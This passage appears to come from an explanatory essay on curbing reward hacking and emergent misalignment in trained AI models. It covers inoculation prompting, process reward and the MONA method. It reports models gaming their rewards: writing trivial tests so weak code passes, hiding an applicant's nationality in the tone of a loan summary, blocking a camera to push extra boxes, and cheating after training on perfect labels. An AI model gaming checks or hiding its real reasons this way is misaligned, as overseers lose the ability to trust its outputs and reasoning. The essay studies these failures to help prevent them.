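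Changed context can't explain everything, though. Wichers and colleagues tried four irrelevant instructions in the programming experiment, and all of them worked much worse than an instruction to cheat. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2 or 0.3%. It worked better than placebo instructions, and some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation instruction. If the models had only learned to misbehave after that instruction, including it should have brought all the misbehaviour back.

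The perfect-labels result is also hard to explain as a response to a change of context, because the model cheated more even though the encouraging instruction was absent during both training and testing.

The robot's designers would take different precautions depending on which explanation is right. If inoculation changes which tendency gains strength, they could safely let the robot make some mistakes with permission. If inoculation only ties a bad tendency to the permission, the tendency remains, and an innocent remark might trigger it.

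### Stopping credit at each step

Developers can also use step-by-step reward, or process reward, in which a person or program scores each step of the reasoning. A bad step can then lose reward even if the final answer is right.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward on a task in which a model explains decisions by citing the features behind them. When the reward came from an exact check of the explanation, 150 training steps raised the score on new problems from 0.73 to an average of 0.87. When only the outcome was rewarded, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps, and its score fell to 0.71. GRPO-style training has this weakness because it gives answers an advantage of zero when they all get the same score.

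A different problem arose when one version checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to cite unnecessary ones too. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered.

Scoring each step doesn't by itself prevent later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. An early step can still gain credit because it makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut this connection. Ordinary training reinforces a step according to its own reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, uses only this:

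credit for a step = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer approves a step if it looks useful for the future, but must judge it without seeing the outcome. TAMER similarly relies on its trainers' foresight.

The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The model was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests it had never seen.

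In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, the model's score dropped sharply. The MONA model's score didn't change, and was about as high as possible without knowing the nationality.

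The third environment was a simple grid in which a program earned reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task after one box went in. Programs that learned from rewards further ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The MONA program pushed in one box and stopped.

The approval has to come from judgement, not results. In the loan task, the team tried basing approval on what a frozen copy of the model did with each summary. The summaries began revealing the hidden nationality again, because those that did led to better decisions.

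A model trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and don't recommend it for current systems. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just lists the expected answers.

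The robot's three thoughts would probably all fall within one step, the handover, so MONA wouldn't separate them. MONA could stop a later reward from reinforcing an earlier trick, such as oversalting the dinner to make the person thirsty. But a brain-like AI might still think of that plan by itself, because it would use its world model to look ahead and its critic to judge what it foresaw.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

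In the loan task, anyone who read a single summary would have thought the model was weighing income and job. The researchers discovered the real reason for the decision only by changing the applicant's nationality and running the model again. The thoughts a model writes down may therefore not be the ones a reward strengthens.

One reader of the perfect-labels study argued that training on an answer clearly makes the model more likely to write that line of reasoning again, but may not strengthen the internal computation that first produced it. Training changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes the same words more likely, and a different computation might do that just as well. The reader thought it was probably largely true that training strengthens the original computation, but was less sure of this than of the effect on the written reasoning.

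An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues gives some idea of how much the written reasoning matters. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written by another model, with an inoculation instruction that asked for wrong answers. When the other model had not reasoned first, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 18.4% of the time if the inoculation instruction was present. When the other model had reasoned first and the training examples included its reasoning, the figure was 3.1%. The reasoning often gave an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user wanted one.

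But when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it, the figure was 6.3%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on including the innocent thoughts. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the empty markers where the reasoning had been may have had some effect. The answers may also have differed.

In the perfect-labels study, Azarbal looked at ten random training examples and judged the reasoning in seven of them innocent. Developers could delete the suspicious examples and train only on the rest. This would solve the problem if the suspicious sentences made the model cheat. But if they were only a sign of something else in how the model had approached the task, deleting them would remove the evidence and leave the cause in place.
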